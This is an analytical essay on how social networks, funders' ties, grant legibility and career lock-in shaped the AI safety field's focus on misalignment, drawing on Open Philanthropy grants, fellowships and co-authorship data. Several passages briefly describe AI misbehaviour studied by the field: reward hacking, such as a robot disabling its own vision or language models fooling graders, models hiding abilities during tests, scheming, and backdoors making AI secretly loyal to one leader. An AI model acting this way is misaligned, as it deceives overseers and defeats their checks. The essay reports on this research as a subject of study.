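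In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed told Hendrix that she had noticed a tightly clustered community while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the community large sums through his FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors regarded this money as an ordinary grant and used it to buy time off from teaching. Ahmed also kept meeting people who disagreed with some of the community's ideas but liked the people in it. So money and friendship can bring in people who don't share the community's beliefs, and they may work on misalignment anyway because that is the work available.

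Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and deliberately left out parallel ones, such as AI ethics. Cancer researchers also have conferences, mentors and prizes, so without a comparison group the study cannot show whether AI safety passes on its beliefs more strongly than other fields do. The study also concerns the belief that AI threatens humanity, which people can hold while prioritizing misuse over misalignment.

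How it was published is another reason for some caution. It appeared in a special issue for work on power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and the contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors told Hendrix they wanted to resist pressure from earlier reviewers, who had objected to such papers for being negative or for generalizing about people. Sympathetic reviewers may have been less likely to ask for the missing comparison.

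### Ties between a funder and the people it funded

Open Philanthropy's personal ties are the best documented. In its May 2016 post arguing for work on AI risk, it presented its contacts in effective altruism as an advantage, since many of the people most active on the subject belonged to that movement. It gave the example of Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI.

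Karnofsky reasoned that clumsy work on AI risk could do harm, for example by making AI researchers hostile to the whole subject, and that a funder who knew both the safety groups and the leading researchers would be better able to avoid this. In the same post, he listed as a reservation that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber", with their closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing their views, but he did not think this defeated the case.

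Karnofsky did try to get outside opinions. Over a couple of months, the foundation asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it had no strong relationship with, looking especially for sceptics, and 25 agreed. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected and came away slightly more positive. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined, and most of the 25 had spent little time on the question.

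The ties also extended to decisions that looked independent. Outside experts chose the winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition, but according to Open Philanthropy, its adviser Amodei was on the panel.

The $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how close the connections could be. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to the foundation, and they lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and another member would oversee its work on safety and governance.

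The foundation gave substantial reasons for the grant. It thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organizations most likely to matter if transformative AI came early, and OpenAI's later importance supports this judgement. But the foundation relied largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Friendship may have given the foundation unusually good information while also making that information hard to assess impartially.

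As part of the partnership, Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected his first priority there to be arguing for alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". His second was to argue for intensive analysis of future policy challenges, which could have included misuse. But Amodei's 2015 warning about powerful organizations had reached the foundation through the same network, so close ties alone can't explain why people acted on one warning more than another.

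Nobody outside the foundation can check how typical the OpenAI grant was. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires staff to disclose relevant relationships internally before anyone approves a grant, and argues that ruling out grantees whom staff know would miss some of the best opportunities. In August 2017 the foundation generally stopped publishing these disclosures and removed most of the old ones to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. The motive is reasonable, but without the disclosures researchers can't count the grants that involved personal ties or compare their results with those of other grants.

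### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure how often AI safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study present harms such as biased algorithms. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then linked co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set.

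In this network, 83.1% of collaborations joined two authors from the same side. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, the figure would have been about half, because the sides are of similar size. Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

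The real separation is probably smaller than 83.1% suggests. Authors were labelled by the keywords in their own papers, so a joint paper pushes both authors towards the same label, even if neither cares which side the other is on. Shuffling the labels does not remove this effect. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network had published work with keywords from both sides. The overall figure matches the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if the calculation has no mixed group, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left these authors out or assigned each to a side.

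They also stress how few people connect safety and ethics. The best connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the general structure of co-authorship networks.

The data omit preprints and forum posts, where much safety research first appears. They also can't show whether the gap between the fields or their different priorities came first, since people with different priorities will tend to write separate papers. Few ethics researchers work on bioterrorism, so the gap does little to explain why the safety field has done less on misuse. The gap may matter more for power concentration, because ethics researchers have long asked who controls AI systems and who can hold those people to account.

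### What mentors offer to teach

Fellowships are now a main route into AI safety research, and their project lists show what newcomers can learn. MATS, the largest source of detailed figures, describes its focus as reducing risks from unaligned AI. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places with about 100 mentors. Each stream gathers fellows and mentors around a shared research agenda, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

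Fellows have some say in their projects. In one MATS stream, on defence against cyberattacks, mentors set the project's direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In the stream that Anthropic staff run, mentors pitch projects and fellows can pitch their own. Its topics include AI control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it tried to cause harm), the supervision of systems whose work people can't easily check, and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). Most of these topics address misalignment. Anthropic also runs a separate fellowship with a similar list of topics, and more than 200 people have joined that fellowship since early 2025.

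SPAR, a part-time remote programme, covers a broader range of topics. It offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026, including about 58 on alignment, evaluations and control and about 45 on policy and governance. A large minority of the projects were therefore not technical alignment research, though the categories don't show what share concerned misalignment, because a policy project can concern any danger.

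The programmes are also covering more topics. SPAR accepted biosecurity projects for the first time in that round, and MATS added a biosecurity track for autumn 2026. These additions show that the programmes can go beyond their founders' concerns, but not how many people will work on biosecurity.

Organizers with broad concerns still depend on the mentors they can find. Sydney AI Safety's 2026 fellowship lists loss of control, pandemics, war between great powers, cyberattacks, information warfare and gradual disempowerment among its concerns, but warns applicants that mentors may be harder to find for some of them. Current mentors learned their subjects in the field as it was when they trained. SPAR asks its most junior mentors, including current MATS fellows, to propose projects close to their existing research. This protects students from bad supervision, but it also delays work on new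 topics until someone senior takes them up. SPAR also says that many mentors later hire their mentees or invite them back.

### The argument about insularity

Many people in the field worry that it is too closed. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews conducted with safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, found insularity and too little independent thought among the most common mistakes respondents named. The interviews also give some reassurance. Seven respondents accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, but two explicitly rejected it, and the interviewer met more opposition to standard views than expected. However, the interviewer had looked for people with diverse opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample probably overstates the disagreement.

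Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the fullest case against close ties within the field. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article describes a field whose members often live, work and socialize together in a few places, mainly London and the San Francisco Bay Area. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and another funder with ties to effective altruism. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods.

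Researchers quoted in Transformer raised a related concern about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Most of these papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics compared them to scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago and read too much into what the apes did. If the comparison is fair, the network also affects the evidence about misalignment, so even newcomers who weigh that evidence carefully can inherit a bias.

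The defence of hiring through networks starts from practical needs. Alex Altair, an independent researcher hiring for a new team, told Transformer that people he already knows are much easier to assess than strangers from the internet. Academic review takes at least three months, which is a long time in AI. Some employers also want assurance that a recruit will stay loyal to the purpose of the work. In casebash's *Shortform*, a forum user argues for more careful hiring because when former staff go on to speed up AI development, they damage trust and make it harder for their old employers to raise money.

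Outsiders also helped create the separation. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal. People whom universities would not hire had to build their own institutions, and they staffed them with one another. This explains why the network is close, but a network can transmit a priority equally well whether or not it formed for good reasons.

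### How long referrals can preserve a priority

A small model shows how much referrals can do. Suppose that 90% of a field puts misalignment first and that each new cohort replaces the last. Referrals fill 80% of the places with people who mirror the current staff. The other 20% of places go to people from an outside pool, 40% of whom favour misalignment. In the next cohort, the share who favour misalignment is

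0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

The share favouring misalignment falls to 72%, 66%, 60% and 56% in the next four cohorts. After *n* cohorts it is 40% + 50% × 0.8ⁿ, so it approaches the outside pool's 40% whatever the founders believed. Real staff don't all leave at once, which slows the change. If each cohort replaced only a quarter of the field, 79% would still favour misalignment after five cohorts, but the long-run share would again be 40%.

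Referrals alone therefore delay change but can't prevent it. The priority lasts only if the network also influences outside applicants, either by changing their beliefs or by attracting only those who agree. The next table shows what happens when the pool changes in the original model, in which each cohort replaces the last.

| Recruits from outside the referral network | Share favouring misalignment after five cohorts | Long-run share |
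|---|---|---|
| 40% favour misalignment | 56% | 40% |
| Half mirror the field, and 40% of the rest favour misalignment | 70% | 40% |
| People who favour misalignment are six times as likely to apply | 83% | 80% |
| All mirror the field | 90% | 90% |

The third row may describe the most realistic danger. If a programme's stated purpose is to reduce the risk from unaligned AI, people who fear something else will often not apply, so the programme can judge every applicant fairly and still end up with a lopsided cohort. The student groups and career advice in the 2023 survey suggest that the network strongly influenced the pool at that time.

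That influence may have weakened since. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and people no longer need a friend in the movement to hear that AI could be dangerous. The most important data missing from the model is whether the new applicants fear the same things as the earlier ones.

### Shared arguments or shared friends

People may agree because they have heard the same good arguments. Most doctors learned from other doctors that smoking causes cancer. Medical schools select and train their members far more strictly than AI safety does, yet the doctors' agreement is still well founded. Defenders of the field can argue that people likewise came to understand the arguments about misalignment by joining the network where they were being made. The comparison is limited, though, because claims about AI catastrophes can't yet be checked against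 outcomes the way the doctors' belief can be against death rates.

Better data could show how far fellowships change people's views and how far they select people who already hold them. A fellowship could ask all applicants to rank the dangers of AI before selecting anyone, then ask them again two years later. Applicants who only just got in should resemble those who only just missed out, so a later difference between the two groups would show the fellowship's effect. MATS would be well placed to try this, since in summer 2026 it replaced separate reviews by each stream with a central review.

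A difference would still not show whether fellows had responded to arguments or to the people around them. To find out, a programme could give every fellow the best cases for misalignment, misuse and power concentration, then randomly assign mentors to fellows willing to work on any of the three. If arguments drive fellows' views, their rankings of these risks should end up much the same whoever their mentor was. If the rankings move towards the mentor's own, personal influence explains part of them. The programme could also give the same texts to people who have no contact with the field. If those readers reached the fellows' ranking, the network would look much more like a place where people meet good arguments than like the source of their agreement.

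## Research that grantmakers could judge

Newcomers to AI safety can stay only if someone pays for their work. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, found some proposals much easier to assess than others. If proposals on misalignment were easier to assess, they could have attracted more money than proposals on misuse or power concentration, even from grantmakers who worried equally about all three.

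### Legibility and tractability

Legibility, or how easily a grantmaker can judge a project, is different from tractability. They often go together, because researchers who can't tell whether an idea works have trouble improving it. But a team could write a chemistry quiz for chatbots and publish the scores every month without making anyone safer. A retired diplomat could spend five years talking to officials in two rival countries and help to prevent an arms race in military AI, yet have nothing to show a funder until the governments sign a treaty. Even then, she might be unable to prove that she had helped.

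Even a funder that handles uncertainty correctly will favour work that is easier to judge. For example, a funder might receive 1,000 proposals for experiments and 1,000 for policy work, with quality following the same bell curve in both groups. The 159 proposals in each group that are more than one standard deviation above average are better than the funder's other uses for the money. The funder's typical error in judging quality is half a standard deviation for experiments and two standard deviations for policy work. A proposal that looks excellent on an unreliable assessment is probably closer to average than it looks, so the funder should mark it down. If it does this correctly, it will approve 132 experiments but only 13 policy projects.

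A shortage of staff adds to the effect. If a policy proposal takes 100 hours to assess and an experiment takes 20, staff can assess five experiments in the time one proposal takes. In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that senior staff time was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy, and that by default he preferred causes with "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate fairly quickly. AI risk had few such grants and he prioritized it anyway, so the preference did not decide his choice of cause. It could still have affected which grants came first within AI risk.

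### A list of problems and some initial conversations

Karnofsky's post contains the best evidence that misalignment research benefited from being easy for grantmakers to judge. For accident risks, he could list technical problems researchers might start on at once, such as designing systems that learn people's values, don't seize control of their own rewards, and notice when their inputs have changed. For misuse, Open Philanthropy was "having initial conversations" about which risks mattered most, and hoped these would help it find potential grantees. A grantmaker could therefore match a researcher to a task on misalignment, but did not yet know what work to ask for on misuse. Karnofsky put both dangers in the highest category, so a lower ranking of misuse does not explain this difference.

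The gap did depend on whom the foundation had asked. Over the previous months it had worked with several machine learning researchers, as technical advisers, to identify the most important technical challenges. Karnofsky thought AI researchers were the best people to make many of the judgements he needed, including which technical problems looked tractable. That is sensible for technical problems, but a foundation with advisers from counterterrorism or the study of dictatorships might have had a list of misuse problems by then too. Which research a grantmaker can judge depends partly on the grantmaker, so funding research that is easy to judge can perpetuate the interests of a field's founding network.

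Karnofsky had another reason for caution about funding work on misuse, which would have applied even if he could have assessed every proposal perfectly. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably do more harm than good, for example by slowing useful systems or driving research abroad. He worried that if the foundation paid people to think and talk about misuse, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which might bring on premature regulation. This concern did not rule out all such work, because he also thought premature regulation was already a risk and credible public analysis might help prevent it.

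Open Philanthropy's page on the programme reflected the same division of labour. The funder offered support for "technical research that could reduce the risk of accidents", and for strategic and policy work to prepare society for major advances in AI. A computer scientist reading the page would have seen a place for herself in work on accidents but not on misuse.

### How a worry became a set of experiments

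Within weeks, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published a much more detailed list of technical problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described five that they considered "ready for experimentation today". Four of the six authors (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky updated his May post on 24 June to point readers to the paper.

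Bostrom's superintelligence that consumes the solar system to solve a mathematical problem is not something anyone can test. Amodei and colleagues thought that such extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make discussion speculative and imprecise. They wrote about a robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
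- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people have time to answer only a few of its questions.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out ways of mopping, but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

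"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turns the worry about side effects into a series of research tasks. A researcher might penalize a robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing the room too. A better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The researcher could also penalize the robot for gaining influence, measured by how precisely it can control its surroundings. By that measure, though, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for very little, because the robot can only press it or not press it.

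Researchers can demonstrate many flaws like these in a simulated room, and a reviewer can check whether the next proposal avoids them. This makes the work easier to judge, but a method that protects vases in simulation won't necessarily restrain a system that knows when people are testing it. Some of the problems have lasted. In 2025, Open Philanthropy was still asking for research on reward hacking, by then in language models that learn to fool the people who grade their answers.

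"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" strongly supported work on privacy, security and policy, but focused on accidents. The founding institutes' report on malicious use followed 20 months later, and its advice about when to withhold research is much harder to test than a robot's behavior. The technology of the time probably contributed to this difference. In 2016 a student could study misalignment on a small scale by making a simple program cheat at a video game. Researchers couldn't study AI-assisted bioterrorism this way, because no AI system could yet give a would-be terrorist much help with biology.

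### What the 2025 call for proposals paid for

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. The table sorts the areas by threat model, based on the descriptions in the call and in the detailed guide published with it (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Some areas could reasonably go in another row.

| What the areas serve | Number of areas | Examples |
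|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 6 | Models that pretend to share their developers' goals, or hide dangerous abilities during tests |
| Understanding and predicting models, mainly to detect or prevent misalignment | 9 | Interpretability, estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour |
| Both misalignment and misuse | 5 | Jailbreaks, backdoors, unlearning |
| Any threat model | 1 | Conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI |
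| Misuse alone | 0 | |
| Power concentration | 0 | |

Even the five shared areas lean towards misalignment. On jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy cared more about inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident than about users who ask for something harmful. In its guide, it mentions attackers when discussing control evaluations, which test whether a model could sabotage its developers unnoticed, but says it is most interested in misalignment. Unlearning, the area with the clearest link to misuse, is the only one of the five that Open Philanthropy did not mark as a favourite.

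This count does not show that legibility produced the emphasis on misalignment. The call began by naming misalignment as the risk to prepare for, so the grantmaker had settled on the danger before choosing the research areas. It also referred applicants with other ideas to separate calls on AI governance and on capability tests.

The call does show that legibility affected the choice between kinds of misalignment research. Open Philanthropy told applicants that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a list of the most important topics. It set a high bar for three areas: conceptual research on AI risk, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and AI designs that are easier to understand. Its guide gives two reasons. The areas had made little clear progress or had attracted more interest than their tractability deserved,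 and the foundation might lack the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones. Only the second reason is about legibility. Together, the two reasons moved money away from theories about superintelligence and towards experiments on existing models, but both kinds of work are mainly about misalignment.

### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI received funding even though its research was hard to judge, so legibility can't have decided everything. Much of its research concerned "logical uncertainty", or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove or disprove. MIRI hoped this theory would help people design highly reliable AI systems. When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI in 2016, it found this work "especially difficult to evaluate".

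The foundation put unusual effort into evaluating MIRI's research. Its technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results that MIRI had chosen. Daniel Dewey, a staff member who had once been a research associate at MIRI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a whole day. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one praised a paper that few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to reducing the risk, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

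MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time for a long exchange with its researchers. If that was right, the verdict was weak evidence of whether MIRI had made progress. Open Philanthropy admitted that few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

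The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 but declined to give it $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its reasons for the grant included MIRI's early work on alignment, the people it had inspired, the time its staff had spent on the review, and the chance that the reviewers were wrong. The foundation also called MIRI a "shovel-ready" opportunity because the organization already worked on AI risk full time and could use the money. An organization can therefore be easy for a grantmaker to assess even when its research is not. The foundation expected that renewing the grant after two years would require a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other benefit.

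The increase came sooner than that, when Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called this by far the largest contribution MIRI had ever received. The biggest change in the case for funding MIRI was a very positive review of one result by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after hearing from its advisers. In the same year, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $2.4 million over four years to Yoshua Bengio and other leading academics in Montreal, about half as much per year as MIRI received. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years, and saw much the same arguments for and against as before.

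These grants show that the foundation did not pay only for work it could judge. They are consistent with the weaker claim that it gave more when it had evidence of a project's quality, because a single credible review helped raise MIRI's yearly support to two and a half times its earlier level. Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI, despite the difficulty of judging its work, because it thought MIRI shared its values unusually closely and wanted to recognize what MIRI had done for the field. A new organization with an equally obscure plan to prevent misuse would have had no such history, so trust in established groups may have protected the founders' concerns even when work on them was hard to judge.

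### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Some of the work that is easiest for grantmakers to judge concerns misuse. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to test what AI agents can do in the real world, and it awarded $25 million. It wanted to know, among other things, how close agents were to being able to steal billions of dollars, kill thousands of people or develop bioweapons. Here a clear way to measure results brought money to a subject that matters for misuse. Open Philanthropy excluded proposals to measure models' alignment or values.

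Governments soon used the results. According to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, British and American government institutes ran two of the tests, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The timing of the funding also fits the legibility explanation, since language models had just become good enough to test for such abilities. But the same progress made misuse more likely, so grantmakers who set priorities deliberately would have paid for these tests at about the same time.

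In its 2025 call for harder tests, Coefficient Giving named four capabilities of particular interest:

- doing AI research
- mastering unfamiliar adversarial environments
- undermining human oversight
- carrying out cyberattacks

Mastering adversarial environments and undermining oversight matter mainly to people who fear losing control of AI, while cyberattacks also matter to people worried about misuse. Biology was not on the list, though applicants could argue for other capabilities. A benchmark can score all of these, so ease of judging is a poor explanation for the tilt towards loss of control.

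A division of labour probably explains part of it. Open Philanthropy gave $4 million over three years to SecureBio, which works against catastrophic pandemics, and separately paid the group to build a public dashboard showing how AI models score on biology tests. In 2026 the foundation's biosecurity team, by then part of Coefficient Giving, invited proposals to address AI's potential to help people make biological weapons.

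Capability tests can also be easy to score but hard to learn from. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, but the result does not show whether it could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Coefficient Giving wanted tests on which a high score would itself be strong evidence that a model could do serious harm.

Researchers can at least improve such tests, which may eventually change how much people worry. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) has pointed out that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. When they first hear of a possible catastrophe, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being as bad as it sounds. They will usually find it less dangerous than that if they can study it well, but otherwise they stay at 10%. He suggested that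 concern about misalignment might mostly reflect how hard the risk is to analyse, though it could still be perfectly rational.

His argument is about how legible a danger is, but grantmakers care about how legible a project is. Misalignment may have benefited in both respects. Nobody could show that a future superintelligence would be safe, so the worry persisted. Researchers could also propose experiments on reward hacking that reviewers could check.

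### Power concentration

Power concentration is hard to measure. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists the concentration of resources and power among the problems that its author fears the relevant people may never fully understand. The topic is also politically sensitive, because warning that a particular government or company might use AI to seize power is an accusation.

Difficulty of measurement alone does not seem to have deterred funders. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI's mathematics, and its call for work on AI governance covered law, international governance and strategic analysis. It assessed the governance proposals partly on the applicants' strategic judgement and theory of change, or how they expected the work to lead to the intended result. Research on how to stop a president from using AI to cancel elections is no harder to assess than much of this work.

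The documented reason for caution about this kind of work is political. Karnofsky feared premature regulation, and that fear applied here too, because he counted AI in the hands of authoritarians as misuse. A general fear of politics doesn't explain the caution, because the foundation was already working on immigration policy in 2016. Karnofsky's reason also dates from 2016, so it explains little about decisions made after governments had begun to regulate AI.

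Part of the problem was also measurable by 2025. Someone who wants an army's AI systems to obey him alone could plant a backdoor in them. Research on backdoors was among Open Philanthropy's favourite topics that year, but the foundation justified it in its guide by citing misalignment that arises by itself and attackers who tamper with models, and did not mention leaders who want secretly loyal machines. The foundation could have judged work on that threat but did not ask for it, which suggests that difficulty of measurement was not the main obstacle. Few people may have proposed anything, since most projects in this area were still at the early stage that Todd described.

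### When it makes sense to fund what one can judge

Grantmakers have good reasons to prefer work they can judge. If they can't tell good research from bad, their money will tend to go to whoever writes the most persuasive proposal, and they won't know when to stop funding a line of work. Researchers need feedback too, and a topic without it may occupy talented people for years. In 2016, when the foundation had few staff for AI and the field was small, clear problems were a good way to bring in researchers who might later take on vaguer problems.

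This reasoning fails if a funder treats its own ignorance as evidence that a project is weak. In the example with 1,000 proposals of each kind, the policy projects were as good as the experiments. If the funder learned to assess policy proposals as well as it assesses experiments, it would approve 132 of them instead of 13, and the expected benefit from policy grants, beyond what the same money would achieve elsewhere, would rise about thirtyfold. Hiring someone who understands the subject would then be very valuable, but it would be worth little if better assessment only confirmed that most of the proposals were poor. A funder has to try it on a small scale to find out which is the case.

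Research that grantmakers can judge can also lose its value because others will do it anyway. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that companies and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI system while it has problems that they can see and understand. Solving those problems may then only lead them to deploy dangerous AI sooner, while problems that leaders overlook stay unsolved. The argument probably overstates how careful companies are, since they have released many models that users could easily jailbreak. It is more convincing as a reason to think that visible problems are less neglected, because a problem that is clear to a grantmaker is often clear to a company with a much larger research budget.

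The case for relying on familiar topics was weaker in 2025 than in 2016. Open Philanthropy said it could spend substantially more than $40 million if it received enough good applications, so it was not short of money. It also had a cheap way to explore work it found hard to judge. For new approaches to aligning superintelligence, it was willing to consider "planning grants" of three or six months, which pay applicants to develop an idea into a full proposal. A similar grant could give a constitutional lawyer three months to turn a worry about AI and coups into a project that grantmakers could assess.

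## Lock-in through organizations, careers and money

A small grant can pay one lawyer to spend three months on AI and coups. Moving a large part of the field to a different danger would be much harder, because people have spent years building skills, organizations and budgets around misalignment. If that difficulty keeps people working on misalignment even where they would now choose something else, the field's emphasis is an example of lock-in.

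### What makes a change expensive

Suppose a researcher does work worth 10 units a year on misalignment. She thinks she could do work worth 13 units a year on another danger, but she would first need two years of retraining, during which she would produce only 2 units a year. If she switched, she would produce more over ten years (108 units against 100) but less over five (43 against 50). She would need a little more than seven years to make up for the output lost in retraining, and many people in AI safety expect transformative AI sooner than that. That expectation makes their work urgent, and it also gives them a good reason to keep working on misalignment.

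A student who needs two years of training for either topic should choose the other danger straight away. Newcomers can therefore change a field faster than veterans can, as long as someone can teach them.

Researchers need less retraining to change topics when their methods carry over. Someone who searches models for hidden goals can use much the same techniques to look for a backdoor that makes a model loyal to one politician, but would have to start again to work on vaccines or electoral law.

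Some organizations are named after the problem, such as the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021. Their staff and donors came because they cared about alignment, and a director who wanted to switch to preventing bioweapons attacks would have to persuade or replace many of them. But a group named for alignment can still be shut down. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, after both of the team's leaders left.

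Funders draw boundaries too. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it reorganized its grantmaking into 13 funds. Its staff find most grants through their own research, not through applications. Each team looks for projects that fit its fund's theme, so a project that falls between two funds depends on one of the teams taking an interest. Work on AI-assisted bioweapons could fit the AI fund or the biosecurity fund. A plan to protect elections from a president with an obedient AI police force fits no fund as obviously, though the AI fund's title, "Navigating Transformative AI", is broad enough to include it.

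Nobody can reassign researchers across AI safety the way a company can reassign its staff. In the discussion under Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on the history of alignment research, one reader argued that junior researchers instead copy the most respected groups. The reader gave the example of AI control, which Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, had taken up for reasons specific to its own position. Many of its imitators never learned those reasons. Short grants and training programmes made this worse, because participants had to start experiments within days. The reader wondered whether about ten of the main organizations should merge under one head who could reassign people. That would make it easier to change priorities, but much of the field would then depend on one person's choice of which danger to work on.

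### Why AI companies pay for alignment work

Ngo's essay is mainly about AI companies, which pay for alignment work when it improves their products. They would keep paying for this work even if every foundation changed its priorities.

The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one about 900 times, so nobody had to define a backflip. The researchers hoped this would help with goals that people can't specify in code, which are a common source of misalignment. Around 2018 several of them proposed ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges.

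According to Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, engineering practice soon moved beyond these proposals. A language model that has not been trained to follow instructions only continues a text, so it may answer a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, which it had trained to follow instructions using human feedback, an alignment method. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of a model over a hundred times larger, with 175 billion, that had learned only from examples.

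ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It drew on InstructGPT and on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, presenting it as an alignment project because a model that can look things up may be more honest. DeepMind took a similar path after Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate, arrived from OpenAI. He helped start DeepMind's first large language model, then led work on a chatbot that learned from human feedback. Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment, but the company had to build the assistant first.

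By one keyword count, the number of papers on human feedback and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as training with human feedback became a standard part of building commercial models.

Ngo thinks this history removed most of the difference between alignment research and work that makes AI more capable. In his view, people who wanted influence, or who were afraid to criticize powerful colleagues, accepted almost any argument that building a stronger model would help safety. One such argument was that if companies hold back now, they will leave an "overhang" of easy improvements that someone will later make all at once, so faster progress now would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to algorithms, investment and public awareness, until hardly anything remained that could slow progress later.

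His account is valuable because he was there and includes himself among those who went along. But it depends partly on his memory and his reading of other people's motives. He has withdrawn one of his criticisms of Amodei, and he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has harmed the world.

Christiano has defended his work on human feedback. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo disagrees, citing the InstructGPT comparison and an early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically and, he says, had no training from human feedback. The comparison supports Ngo, but it probably overstates the benefit of human feedback because OpenAI had trained the model to please the kind of rater who judged it.

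The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising systems that people can't easily check, replied under Ngo's essay. He agreed that many of its examples had made AI more profitable and so sped up its development. But he thought this was basically inevitable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A model that ignores its user's wishes is both a safety problem and a bad product. He also argued that the situation would be much worse if, for example, AI systems reasoned in a form that people can't read or were useless for investigating how other AI systems behave. Ngo replied that most of what had gone better than expected was luck.

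They disagree about whether this work did good, but largely agree that companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. That reason also affects the research. The reply's author says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his team's work makes models more valuable. To publish it, he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or worry about speeding up competitors.

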